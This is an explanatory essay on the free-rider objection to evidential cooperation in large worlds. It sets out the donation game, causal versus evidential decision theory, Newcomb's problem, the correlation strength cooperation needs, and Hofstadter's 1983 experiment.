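# The free-rider objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

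## The cooperation proposal and the case for defecting

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. According to ECL, agents who live too far apart to ever affect one another should still promote one another's values, because an agent who decides to help gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere decide the same way. The free-rider objection is that each agent would do better to use its resources for its own values and let the others help.

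Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, worked out the idea at length and called it multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR. "Superrationality" is Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 name for cooperating because people who reason alike will reach the same answer. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical picture with room for a great many agents, including a single infinite space. The current name, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), appears in *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group whose staff did some of this work. CLR does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

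### What the proposal asks for

ECL needs a large universe because agents who reason very similarly are rare. Lukas Gloor concedes in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a 2017 introduction to Oesterheld's paper, that two people on Earth who both like the idea of superrationality may still reason quite differently. But a big enough universe will contain agents who weigh whether to cooperate almost exactly as a given human does.

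The proposal also requires agents to care about what happens in places they can't observe. Help from beyond the horizon is worthless to someone who cares only about their own surroundings, but a person who wants less suffering in the world doesn't usually limit that wish to the part we can observe. Oesterheld also requires that agents can form a usable picture of what the others value, that they have some way to promote it where they are, and that everyone ends up better off if all follow the policy than if nobody does.

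Diminishing returns are one source of such gains. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and who lives where hardly any is left. This person can carry on, adding 1 unit to their own utility and to that of other suffering reducers. Or they can add 100 units for distant agents who care about other things as well, for instance by founding a society of happy people who make art and do science. (Comparing units across agents is a problem in its own right, which Oesterheld sets aside for the example.)

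He then describes the reverse case, an agent who values art and interesting lives, in a world that already has plenty of both but is also full of war, loneliness and suffering wild animals. She could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little of what she cares about. If her numbers match the first agent's, and each uses the opportunity to promote the other's values, each gives up 1 and receives 100.

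Agents need not get help from the same agents they help. A suffering reducer may benefit agents who can do nothing in return, and get help from others they could never benefit. The participants share a policy of promoting other agents' values wherever those values gain much more than the participant's own values lose.

Gloor describes defecting from this policy as pursuing one's own values with zero regard for anyone else's, which requires no malice. His example is a person whose advice is influential. She defects if she steers people towards the causes she cares about, and cooperates if she gives the advice that would work out best across the values of all the participants, perhaps after researching values she does not hold. By that standard, many altruists presumably defect without ever having considered whether to cooperate.

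### The donation game

Oesterheld models the situation with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without communicating with the others. Each C gives $2 to each of the other 19 players, and each D gives $5 to the player who sent it. They play once, and each player cares only about their own bank balance. The letter also says that the organiser picked them because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

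| Your reply | All 19 others reply C | All 19 others reply D |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

In general, if k of the others cooperate, a cooperator receives 2k dollars and a defector receives 2k + 5. But the group as a whole gains more from cooperation. A reply of C creates $38, all of it for other people, while a reply of D creates $5, so twenty cooperators receive $760 in total and twenty defectors receive $100. Even partial cooperation can leave cooperators better off than universal defection would. A cooperator with three cooperating partners receives $6, compared with the $5 that each player gets when everyone defects. But a defector with the same three partners receives $11.

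The game is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry says the puzzle is commonly viewed as a conflict between individual and group rationality, and that this conflict can arise even if the players aren't selfish. If people rationally pursue their goals individually, whatever those goals are, they may all achieve less than if they had not. This matters for ECL because the typical free rider would be an altruist devoted to one cause.

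### The dominance argument

In its strongest form, the argument for D is that you cannot affect how many of the other 19 players reply C, and although you don't know that number, replying D gets you $5 more whatever it is. If all 19 reply C, you get $43 for replying D and $38 for replying C. If none do, you get $5 for D and nothing for C. D therefore dominates C, meaning that it does better in every possible case.

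A defender of D can agree that if everyone reasons like this, everyone ends up with $5, and can regret that outcome, but still see no reason to send C. If you had sent C in that world, the others would still have sent D, and you would have received nothing.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, built a formal model of ECL in which the same reasoning applies to values instead of dollars. If utilities are additive, meaning that what an agent gains from events in one region does not depend on events in any other, then the gain from defecting is a fixed amount, like the $5. In a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, every agent serves only its own values in its own region.

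Treutlein illustrates the temptation with an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's values have diminishing returns that apply separately to each person's spending, so s units from either one give him √(2s). If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

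In a trade that Treutlein does not work through, Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's values and Bob spends 2 on hers. Alice gets 9 + 2 = 11 and Bob gets √2 + √6, about 3.86, so both do better than they would without the trade. But each would do better still by defecting while the other keeps to the trade. Alice would then get 12, and Bob would get √2 + √10, about 4.58.

The argument would need to be restated for agents whose values are not additive. One example is someone who wants to raise the average happiness of all beings everywhere, because the value they place on a local improvement depends on how many beings live elsewhere and how they fare.

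The ways human societies keep free riders in check are not available in ECL. Oesterheld points out that ordinary cooperation benefits the cooperator because other people reward cooperators and punish defectors, which they can do only if they observe what happened. Someone who convincingly pretends to have cooperated can therefore get the same reaction without cooperating. In ECL, a defector doesn't even need to pretend, because no one in another region can observe the defection or respond by withdrawing help later. Treutlein describes the parties' position as a collective prisoner's dilemma because they cannot communicate or enforce an agreement.

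### Causal and evidential decision theory

Whether dominance settles the matter depends on how an agent should treat facts that her choice may reveal but cannot influence. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an act only by what it causes, while under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge it by the outcome to be expected given that she does it. According to Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, both theories recommend the act with the best distribution over outcomes, but CDT does so "holding things outside of your control fixed".

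In the donation game, a follower of CDT who expects n of the others to cooperate uses the same n whichever option she considers. She compares a payoff of 2n for cooperating (C) with 2n + 5 for defecting (D), and defects. For a follower of EDT, the number of cooperators she should expect may depend on whether she chooses C or D. The two numbers can differ greatly when the players think alike, most obviously in a twin prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot game against a copy of yourself who will almost certainly choose as you do.

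David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defended defection even against a copy of oneself. His argument drew on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had introduced to philosophers ten years earlier. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, you get $1,000 more by taking both. But the people who get the million are mostly those who take only the closed box.

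Lewis rewrote the prisoner's dilemma to match Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and a prisoner who leaves it gives the other a million. Whether I get my million then depends on your choice, which I cannot affect, just as in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction I cannot affect. Lewis argued that the prediction need not come before my choice, and that nobody needs to make one. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could be used to predict what I do. The best such process is to put a replica of me in a replica of my predicament and watch what it does. Another person in the same predicament is also a replica of me, though usually a poor one, so Lewis concluded that the two problems are the same.

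Lewis would take the thousand in both, however alike the two prisoners are and "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike". He fully accepts that the players' choices are correlated but holds that this makes no difference, because a player's own choice does not affect whether he receives the million.

Game theorists mostly treat defection as the standard answer in a one-shot dilemma, and Oesterheld cites Ken Binmore for this. Binmore disagrees with Lewis about Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld lists him among the writers who have argued that the problem cannot occur.

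*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether to take both boxes, as Lewis recommends, or only one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* page reports that 31.19% accept or lean towards taking one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks the answers down by specialism, reports that 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

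The survey included only 48 specialists, who were asked about Newcomb's problem rather than ECL and gave no reasons for their answers. Most of them take both boxes, and the standard reason for doing so is dominance. If Lewis is right that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same problem, anyone who takes both boxes for that reason should also defect in ECL.

A follower of CDT sometimes has reason to commit herself to cooperating in advance. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns that someone will copy her atom by atom tonight, and that tomorrow she will play the donation game against the copies. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating before the copying, she causes the copies to cooperate too, which CDT counts as a benefit. This does not help ECL much, because distant civilisations are not copies of anyone's future self, and a resolution made on Earth today has no effect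 on them. Oesterheld allows for a weaker version of the idea if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

Followers of CDT would also make poor partners for anyone else. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a paper on choices by agents who may be one of several similar observers, notes in passing that they will not cooperate with anyone whose decisions are causally unconnected with their own, so it would be foolish to cooperate with them.

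Lewis and Binmore wrote before ECL existed. In the literature on ECL itself, the free-rider objection appears mainly in work by proponents, who then answer it. Gloor, for example, grants that each party would like to be the sole defector, then argues that none can expect to be. DiGiovanni (2025) criticises ECL by name in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, but on different grounds. He suspects that agents' decisions are correlated much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who do not.

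## The reply that defecting is evidence of others' defection

The dominance argument compares C with D while holding the other players' choices fixed. The evidential reply is that a free rider can't assume those choices stay fixed. He hopes to defect while everyone else cooperates, but if the others think as he does, his defection is evidence that they defect too.

### Copies and near copies

Suppose the 19 other players in the donation game are atom-for-atom copies of you, in identical surroundings, and that all of you decide deterministically. Then you must all make the same choice. The $43 for a lone defector and the $0 for a lone cooperator both have probability zero, which leaves $38 if you send C and $5 if you send D. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two outcomes in which the players choose differently are impossible for the same reason.

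Sending D would still pay $5 more than sending C against any fixed number of cooperators, but you should expect 19 cooperators if you send C and none if you send D.

"Correlation" here refers to what you should believe before you decide. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same choice every time, a record of their choices would show no statistical correlation, because the choices would never vary.

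Hofstadter argued from common rationality. Schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and those who do so correctly all get the same result. Rational players who know that they are all rational can likewise expect to agree, so each is in effect comparing a world where everyone sends C with one where everyone sends D. Oesterheld treats this as a case of perfect correlation, but he prefers to argue from similar ways of thinking, since outside a thought experiment no organiser guarantees that the players are rational. Lewis notes in a footnote that two people may also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

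Common rationality alone can't settle the dispute with Lewis. He can agree that rational players all reach the same answer but hold that the answer is D. The arithmetic analogy even fits his view, because preferring 40 doesn't make 507 divided by 13 equal 40. To get from "we will all answer alike" to "so I should send C", a player also needs EDT or a similar theory, which is an unproved premise of the argument from superrationality.

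Functional decision theory (FDT) also supports cooperation between copies, but for a different reason. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) treats your decision as the output of an algorithm that your copy also runs. You control the algorithm's output, so you also control your copy's decision.

Oesterheld moves from exact copies to near copies. One copy may have forgotten a childhood memory, another may be better at basketball, or their letters may be in different fonts. These differences are irrelevant to whether to cooperate, so you should still expect nearly all of the others to choose as you do. Larger differences weaken the correlation, but C is still the better choice as long as sending it raises the expected number of cooperators among the other 19 by more than 2.5. Oesterheld admits that if he received such a letter, he would not think of his reply as determining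 the others' replies with near certainty.

### From the donation game to distant agents

People on Earth usually know a lot about one another, so a person's own choice gives her little extra evidence about what her neighbours will do. In ECL, nobody can observe the distant participants, so a person's own reasoning is one of the few pieces of evidence she has about how they reason.

Defecting is evidence about only some of the other agents. Oesterheld's rule is that acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. For example, someone who cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing from that choice about 19 players who mock superrationality whenever they can.

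The same rule shows what is wrong with the free rider's plan. His reason for defecting is that the others will help his values whatever he does, so he may as well keep his resources. That reason doesn't depend on who he is, where he lives or what he values, so every other participant could use it. If he defects because of it, he should expect the agents who think as he does to defect too, and those are the agents whose help he was relying on.

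This reply can sound like the moral question "What if everybody did that?", which Greene and Levinstein (2020) take up on behalf of consequentialists in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*. Their example is Molly, who supports a candidate but stays home on election day because her vote won't change the result. If enough of the candidate's supporters reason as she does, he may lose. Greene and Levinstein propose to keep judging acts individually but change the decision theory used to choose them. In ECL the question is about prudence as well as morality, because a participant who asks what others would do if they reasoned like her wants to know how much help her own values will get.

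Oesterheld calculates the size of this effect in an idealised case. Each of n perfectly correlated agents can either produce b_u units of value by her own standards or give b_other units to each of k agents picked at random from the n. The units are comparable between agents, and on average, benefiting one agent's values neither helps nor harms the others'.

If I keep the gain for my own values, everyone does the same and I receive b_u. If I help, everyone helps. Each of the n agents then has a k/n chance of picking me, so I can expect

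n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

I should therefore cooperate if and only if k × b_other > b_u.

The number of participants drops out of the condition. In the donation game, k is 19, b_other is $2 and b_u is $5, so the comparison is between $38 and $5. When k is 1, the condition is that b_other exceeds b_u. An agent should then serve a stranger's values whenever she can do so more efficiently than she can serve her own, giving her own no priority. This conclusion is very demanding, and it assumes perfect correlation and perfect symmetry, which Oesterheld calls unrealistic.

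### Trying to be the only defector

A correlated agent might look for a policy that keeps everyone else's cooperation but excuses her from cooperating. Oesterheld discusses several.

If Dennis exempts himself from cooperating, players who reason as he does will exempt themselves too. Dennis would do best if everyone else cooperated, so he might conclude that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players share his wish to be the exception, but they have no reason to make an exception for him. Dana, reasoning the same way, will arrive at "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". If all twenty players exempt themselves, they get $5 each.

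The players might all settle on the same exception, since names break the symmetry between them and an unequal policy is sometimes best for everyone in advance. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes 1,000 identical agents who may each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, all the non-volunteers receive $1 million. Without serial numbers, the agents must all act alike, and none should volunteer. With serial numbers, a policy such as "number 1 volunteers" is possible. According to loops, EDT and CDT agents still don't volunteer, but a version of FDT that selects a policy before looking at the number ranks that policy among the best.

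The donation game offers no such bargain. If 19 players cooperate and Dennis is exempt, he gets $43 and each of the others gets $36, for a total of $727 instead of $760. A player who chose the policy before learning her own name would expect to lose $1.65 by exempting one player at random. Dennis can want the exemption only because he already knows that he is Dennis, and each of the others also knows who they are.

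The reply is weaker against an agent whose position really is unlike everyone else's. Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilisation that comes across a primitive one. Her advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. If she doesn't know whether stronger civilisations exist, sparing this one is evidence that a stronger one would spare hers. But if every civilisation advertised its power, the strongest would know it was the strongest. Oesterheld grants that it would then have no reason to be friendly, unless it had bound itself beforehand or was updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have committed to before receiving the information it now has. So the argument against Dennis needs participants who are, as far as they can tell, in similar positions.

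A more elaborate plan is to become an agent who does the opposite of what the others do, in the hope that one's defection will correlate with their cooperation. Oesterheld objects that such an agent would apparently have to find out what the others are doing, which nobody in ECL can do, and would also have to cooperate whenever they defected. He adds that if she programmed herself to defect regardless of what they did, her choice would not be correlated with anyone else's and would give her no evidence about theirs.

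His most general point is that the modification never helps. An agent who is uncorrelated with the others can defect without adopting a strange new decision procedure. An agent who is correlated with them should expect them to modify themselves too, and so to defect much more than if she had cooperated. The plan is impossible against an exact copy, since both would have to follow the same plan yet make different choices.

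The same objection applies to a simpler trick, in which a player decides on C, concludes that the others have probably decided on C as well, and then switches to D before posting her letter. Her evidence about the others comes from all of her reasoning, including the switch, and players who think like her will switch too.

The last form of free-riding is to cooperate badly. Because no distant agent can see what she does, a participant may be tempted to talk a lot about cooperation but put little effort into it, or to spend her time worrying about how others might cheat. Oesterheld answers that her doing so is evidence that others waste their efforts in the same ways. His symmetric model supports this reply when extended to partial effort. If every agent puts a share e of her resources into helping others and keeps the rest, and returns are proportional to effort, each receives e × k × b_other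 + (1 − e) × b_u. This sum is largest at full effort whenever cooperation is worthwhile at all.

But under Oesterheld's own rule about reasons, it matters why the effort is low. Someone who holds back to save resources should expect others to make the same calculation, while someone who does a poor job because she is ill or lacks information learns much less about others from it.

### Free riders who are not correlated

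This reply applies only to agents whose choices are correlated with those of the people they hope to exploit. If an agent defects because it has never heard of superrationality, or because it always defects, its choice is not evidence about what the cooperators will do. It can come out ahead by accepting their help and keeping its own resources, and the evidential reply gives it no reason to stop.

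Oesterheld accepts this. He supposes that perhaps 99.99% of agents in the multiverse are uncorrelated with us on whether to cooperate, and says it doesn't matter if we inadvertently benefit many free riders. The donation game partly supports him. If only four of the twenty players are perfectly correlated and the other sixteen are certain to defect, the four still do better by cooperating, getting $6 each instead of $5, even though each free rider gets $13.

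With only three correlated players, however, cooperation would bring $4 each, and defecting would be better. Free riders can therefore matter. The symmetric condition hides this because it assumes that all k recipients are themselves correlated cooperators. A version that Oesterheld does not give lets the recipients come at random from a larger population of N agents, of whom only a fraction f are correlated. There are then fN cooperators, and each has a k/N chance of picking me. I can expect f × k × b_other from them, so the condition for cooperating becomes

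f × k × b_other > b_u.

If 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated, f is 0.0001. The suffering reducer who could give up 1 unit to produce 100 for someone else would then expect only 0.01 units in return, so she should defect. For cooperation to be worthwhile, sacrificing 1 unit would have to produce more than 10,000 units for a single random recipient, or 100 units each for more than 100 recipients.

This dilution arises when whatever one recipient gets is lost to the others. Much of the help in ECL doesn't work this way. If a distant cooperator reduces suffering, everyone who wants less suffering gets what they want, whether or not they would have done anything in return. If only one of ten thousand suffering reducers is correlated, that one receives just as much as if the other 9,999 did not exist. Oesterheld is right that free riders do no harm when the help is of this kind.

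Cooperators may still waste resources on values that no correlated agent holds. In that case, the fraction f is instead the share of their help that goes to values with at least one correlated holder. If they divide their efforts equally among 100 value systems and only 20 have such a holder, four fifths of their effort brings them nothing.

Oesterheld's remedy is to exclude agents who never cooperate superrationally. Exclusion rules are usually dangerous because adopting one is evidence that others will adopt rules that exclude you. This rule is safe because every superrational cooperator knows that it doesn't apply to her. It doesn't exclude agents who would cooperate but can't help anyone. Any stricter rule that favoured some cooperators over others would have the same problem as Dennis's exemption. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe which distant agents cooperate, so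 a participant has to judge which values cooperators are likely to hold. Oesterheld adds that correlation comes in degrees, so the boundary is not sharp.

### What a causal decision theorist can still say

A follower of CDT can accept the claims above about what defecting is evidence of and still defect. The pseudonymous writer transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) illustrates the disagreement in *One David Lewis defects on another* with an example of two robots who reason identically about prisoner's dilemmas but are loyal to rival gangs. The writer thinks they should cooperate, because if either had defected, the other would have too. A robot built to reason like Lewis answers that the other robot defected and would have done so regardless.

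Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not fully accepted what his own points implied. On Leslie's view, if I have an exact double in the other half of the universe, then by throwing a stone here I ensure that he throws one there. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that, although it isn't true causation, it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Even if Leslie is right, the guarantee depends on an exact double. Most of the agents with whom ECL recommends cooperating are at best similar to us, and they have different values.

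Opponents of EDT also point to cases where acting on a correlation looks foolish. Oesterheld discusses one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene turns out to cause both the abscesses and the chewing, so chewing is a sign of higher risk even though it protects you. It lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it.

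Oesterheld replies that ECL relies on similarity between decision procedures, not on a gene that influences behaviour, and that some decision theories treat the two differently. He also doubts that EDT recommends giving up gum. The people in the study presumably chewed because the gene made them want to. If you abstain because you have read the study and applied EDT, your abstaining is no evidence about whether you have the gene. The second reply is more useful to a follower of plain EDT, and it fits his rule about reasons. A choice made by weighing the case for ECL is still evidence about agents who weigh the same case.

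A follower of CDT who can precommit before being copied need not make a separate commitment for each case. Oesterheld explains that she can adopt a general policy today of doing whatever she would have committed to today. This policy covers any copy or predictor that models her from tomorrow on. If a predictor examined her yesterday, adopting the policy can't change the prediction, and CDT gives her no reason to take one box. Distant agents who already exist are like yesterday's predictor in this respect.

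### Hedging between the theories

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that a little doubt about CDT can be enough for an altruist to act as EDT recommends.

The example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. One box holds a dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and a second holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that you would take only the second box. Taking both boxes saves one more life under CDT, while taking only the second saves 8.8 more lives in expectation under EDT. A person with 99% confidence in CDT and 1% in EDT, who weighs each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, should take both.

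But if the universe contains many agents who face similar choices, her taking one box is evidence that they do too. That raises the stakes for EDT and leaves them unchanged for CDT. EDT's stakes have to grow by a factor of 11.25 before taking one box becomes the better choice. If her choice makes each of the other agents only 1% more likely to take one box, 1,025 others are enough.

The wager works only for an altruist, because a person who cared only about the patients near her would not care about the doses elsewhere. All the agents in the medical case are saving lives, which an altruist values wherever it happens, but the agents in ECL want different things, so EDT's stakes for each participant depend on how much the others' help promotes her values. Applied to the symmetric model, which MacAskill and colleagues do not discuss, the wager favours cooperating when p × k × b_other > b_u,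 where p is the participant's confidence in EDT. She would need a confidence of a little over 13% in the donation game with perfect correlation, and the suffering reducer who can trade 1 unit for 100 would need just over 1%.

These comparisons assume that a life, or a unit of value, counts equally in both theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend this assumption because EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about what is valuable. They deny that it biases the result toward EDT. To support this, they describe a case in which a correlated evil twin gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that undoes half the good you do. In that case, the twin halves the stakes for EDT and leaves them unchanged for CDT.

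The main objection is to hedging between decision theories at all. If you should take account of your uncertainty between EDT and CDT, you need a further theory of how to do so, and you should presumably be uncertain about that theory too, which starts a regress with no obvious end. One candidate for the further theory is that you should follow whichever decision theory you find most credible, and a committed follower of CDT who accepts this will defect.

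The size of the stakes raises a further worry about hedging. MacAskill and colleagues find that in an infinite universe, on one of the main methods for comparing infinite amounts of value, any confidence in EDT above zero is enough for hedging to favor it. A philosopher who was almost certain that EDT was false would still have to follow it, which some will take as a reason to distrust hedging. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and leave open whether anyone ought to hedge. They argue only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

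## How strong the correlation must be

When correlation is perfect, an agent only has to compare what she gets if everyone cooperates with what she gets if everyone defects. The correlation between agents in distant civilisations is weaker than this, and the weaker it is, the more one agent's help must benefit another for cooperation to be worthwhile.

### The threshold for two agents

Two agents each choose once between keeping a gain of b_u for their own values and producing b_other for the other's. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the other agent cooperates given that I do, and P(C | D) for the probability that she cooperates given that I defect. If I cooperate, I can expect P(C | C) × b_other. If I defect, I can expect P(C | D) × b_other + b_u, since I keep my own gain whatever she does. Cooperating is better when

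(P(C | C) − P(C | D)) × b_other > b_u.

The difference in brackets is the correlation strength, d. Dividing by it gives the condition that Oesterheld reaches:

b_other > b_u / d.

In his example, each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does. Then d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and b_other must exceed 5/3 times b_u. An agent should therefore give up 3 units to produce 6 for the other, but not to produce 4.

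Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. Someone who is 99% sure the other will help if she cooperates, and 98% sure the other will help if she defects, has a d of 0.01, so she can have almost no reason to cooperate even though she is almost certain to receive help.

In the donation game, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. With 19 other players, d, the increase in each one's probability of cooperating, must therefore be above 2.5/19, or about 0.13. A 57% chance that each of them matches your reply is enough.

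*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, an appendix to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a threshold differently. Alice thinks there is some probability that her decision and Bob's are bound to match, and that otherwise his choice is independent of hers. The probability that they are bound to match equals d, because when Bob chooses independently, he is equally likely to cooperate whichever option she takes. So being unsure whether two agents are perfectly correlated has the same effect as being sure that they are weakly correlated.

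The appendix applies this to a game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice should cooperate if the probability exceeds 1/3. The formula gives the same threshold, since defecting always gains her 1 and Bob's cooperation is always worth 3 to her.

If a lone defector gets 5, defecting gains Alice 1 if Bob defects and 2 if he cooperates. Hofstadter (1985) introduces the dilemma with a game of this kind. The threshold in such a game lies somewhere between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how likely Alice thinks Bob is to cooperate if their decisions are unconnected. Agents with additive values avoid this complication in ECL because their gain from defecting is fixed.

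Alice's d describes her beliefs, which may be wrong. *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation* discusses a case in which she wrongly believes that her decision is linked to her partner's. Her partner would have cooperated anyway, so by cooperating she gets less than she would have got by defecting.

### What an agent already knows

Some proponents of evidential reasoning admit that d could be extremely small for real agents. One reason is that evidence adds little once you have better evidence. Warm skin is a sign of fever, but you learn little from it once you have read the thermometer, because the reading "screens off" the warmth. Likewise, if I already know a good deal about how others decide, I learn little more about them from my own decision.

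Oesterheld illustrates this with a devious postal worker. You have written C on a postcard and taken it to the post office. The clerk and his colleagues have watched people play this game for years and can now predict the replies almost perfectly. He tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, then lets you change your answer. You now expect one other player to cooperate whichever letter you send, so C earns you $2 and D earns you $7.

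The postal workers have told every other player much the same thing, which is why nearly all of them defect. News that the others were certain to cooperate would have had the same effect, since D also pays $5 more when the other 19 cooperate. Each player can use the information to her own advantage, but they would all be better off if nobody had it. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

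Nobody will give us predictions about distant civilisations, but we have seen how people around us behave. In a simple model, which is not in Oesterheld's paper, such observations quickly reduce d. Suppose I think of myself and all other players as random draws from one population, and start with no idea what share of it cooperates. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, my own choice shifts the probability that another player cooperates by d = 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of players I have already watched. So d falls from 1/3 with no observations to 1/100 after 97. In the donation game, I should cooperate after watching four people play, but not after watching five.

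The model leaves out any special similarity between me and particular players, which would keep d higher. It also leaves out people's reasons for their choices.

There is some evidence that people cooperate less when they know the other player's choice. Oesterheld cites an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which players defected 97% of the time after learning that the other had defected, 84% after learning that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know the other's choice. That is odd if they were reasoning causally, because someone who would defect in either case should also defect when she doesn't know which case she is in. Evidential reasoning could explain it, since her own choice is evidence about the other player's only while she doesn't know what the other chose. The usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld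 doubts that people have strong evidential intuitions in everyday life.

### Choosing as if one did not know

The postal worker's information does no harm if the players settle on a policy before they hear it. If they all commit to sending C whatever he tells them, he can no longer truthfully predict 18 defections, and each player gets $38. An updateless agent can do the same without an actual commitment, because she follows the policy she would have committed to beforehand. Her decision depends on the d she would have estimated before learning about the other players, which may be much larger.

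The drawback is that she must sometimes act against her own interests as she now understands them. If she believes the postal worker, she expects to lose $5 by sending C but must send it anyway. And her sacrifice is evidence only about players who would disregard the prediction for the same reason.

Another of Oesterheld's examples shows how much an updateless agent may have to give up when his values turn out to be harder to satisfy. Two agents will share a distant cake machine, which makes either strawberry or vanilla. One of them likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will press one button, which sends either, say, 1 cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other. Before they know the flavour, the best plan for both is to send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour the machine makes. If it then makes vanilla, the strawberry lover has to send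 1.2 cakes to the other agent and gets none, although he could have sent himself one.

Oesterheld argues for accepting such losses on the grounds that an agent who had reasoned correctly from the start would have committed to accepting them before the information arrived. An agent who never made that commitment may reasonably ask why she should honour it. Oesterheld mentions justifications that don't rely on precommitment, but calls them more complicated and not well established.

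### What Hofstadter's players did

Hofstadter tried the many-player game on twenty of his friends in 1983, for his column in *Scientific American*. He expected most of them to cooperate. According to the passage Oesterheld quotes, fourteen defected and six cooperated. With the payoffs in Oesterheld's version, the cooperators would have received $10 each and the defectors $17.

Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but defected because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Scott Buresh came closer to superrationality. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process, and he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that six or seven players would cooperate. He then treated that number as fixed, calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much, and defected. He was furious with the other players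 when he heard that most of them had also defected.

None of the cooperators quoted gave a superrational reason. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. By Oesterheld's rule about reasons, a superrational player's own choice would have given her little evidence about what these three would choose.

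Twenty friends of one author are a small and unusual sample, and few of them had probably thought about such problems for long. Still, the result supports Oesterheld's view that people who take superrationality seriously are not strongly correlated with the average person. In the Laplace model, twenty observations reduce d to 1/23, so a new player who knew these results and gave up $5 to cooperate could expect only about $1.65 in return.

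### Many weak correlations

Oesterheld's main answer is that d can be small if there are enough agents. If my cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, I can expect 10 million more cooperators. This is why he applies superrationality to the multiverse and makes little use of it on Earth, where there are fewer agents and the ordinary effects of an action are likely to matter more.

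Multiplying a small probability by a huge number may look like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that it outweighs everything else, however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it. Oesterheld thinks the two cases differ because in ECL the good result is likely. He compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but you can be confident that the box contains many blue ones. If each of a billion agents had an independent 1% chance of being swayed, the number swayed would almost certainly be within 10,000 of 10 million.

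The comparison fails if the effects are not independent. Perhaps there is a 1% chance that all billion agents decide as I do and a 99% chance that none of their decisions is correlated with mine. The expected number of additional cooperators if I cooperate is still 10 million, but most likely there will be none. Doubts about whether one's choices are ever evidence about distant agents have this form, because they apply to every agent at once. Someone who maximises expected value will treat this case and the independent one alike, but someone who distrusts very small probabilities will not. If the 1% were one in a trillion, ECL would look much more like Pascal's mugging.

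Full independence among the other agents' choices is hard to reconcile with the reason for expecting a correlation. If my choice is evidence about a billion agents because we reason alike, their choices are also evidence about one another. The Laplace model falls between the two extremes. In that model, d is 0.01 for a person who has watched 97 players split about evenly. Among a billion other players, she expects about 500 million cooperators, with a standard deviation of about 50 million, and her own choice moves that estimate by 10 million. She can't be nearly certain of the gain, but it doesn't depend on a remote possibility.

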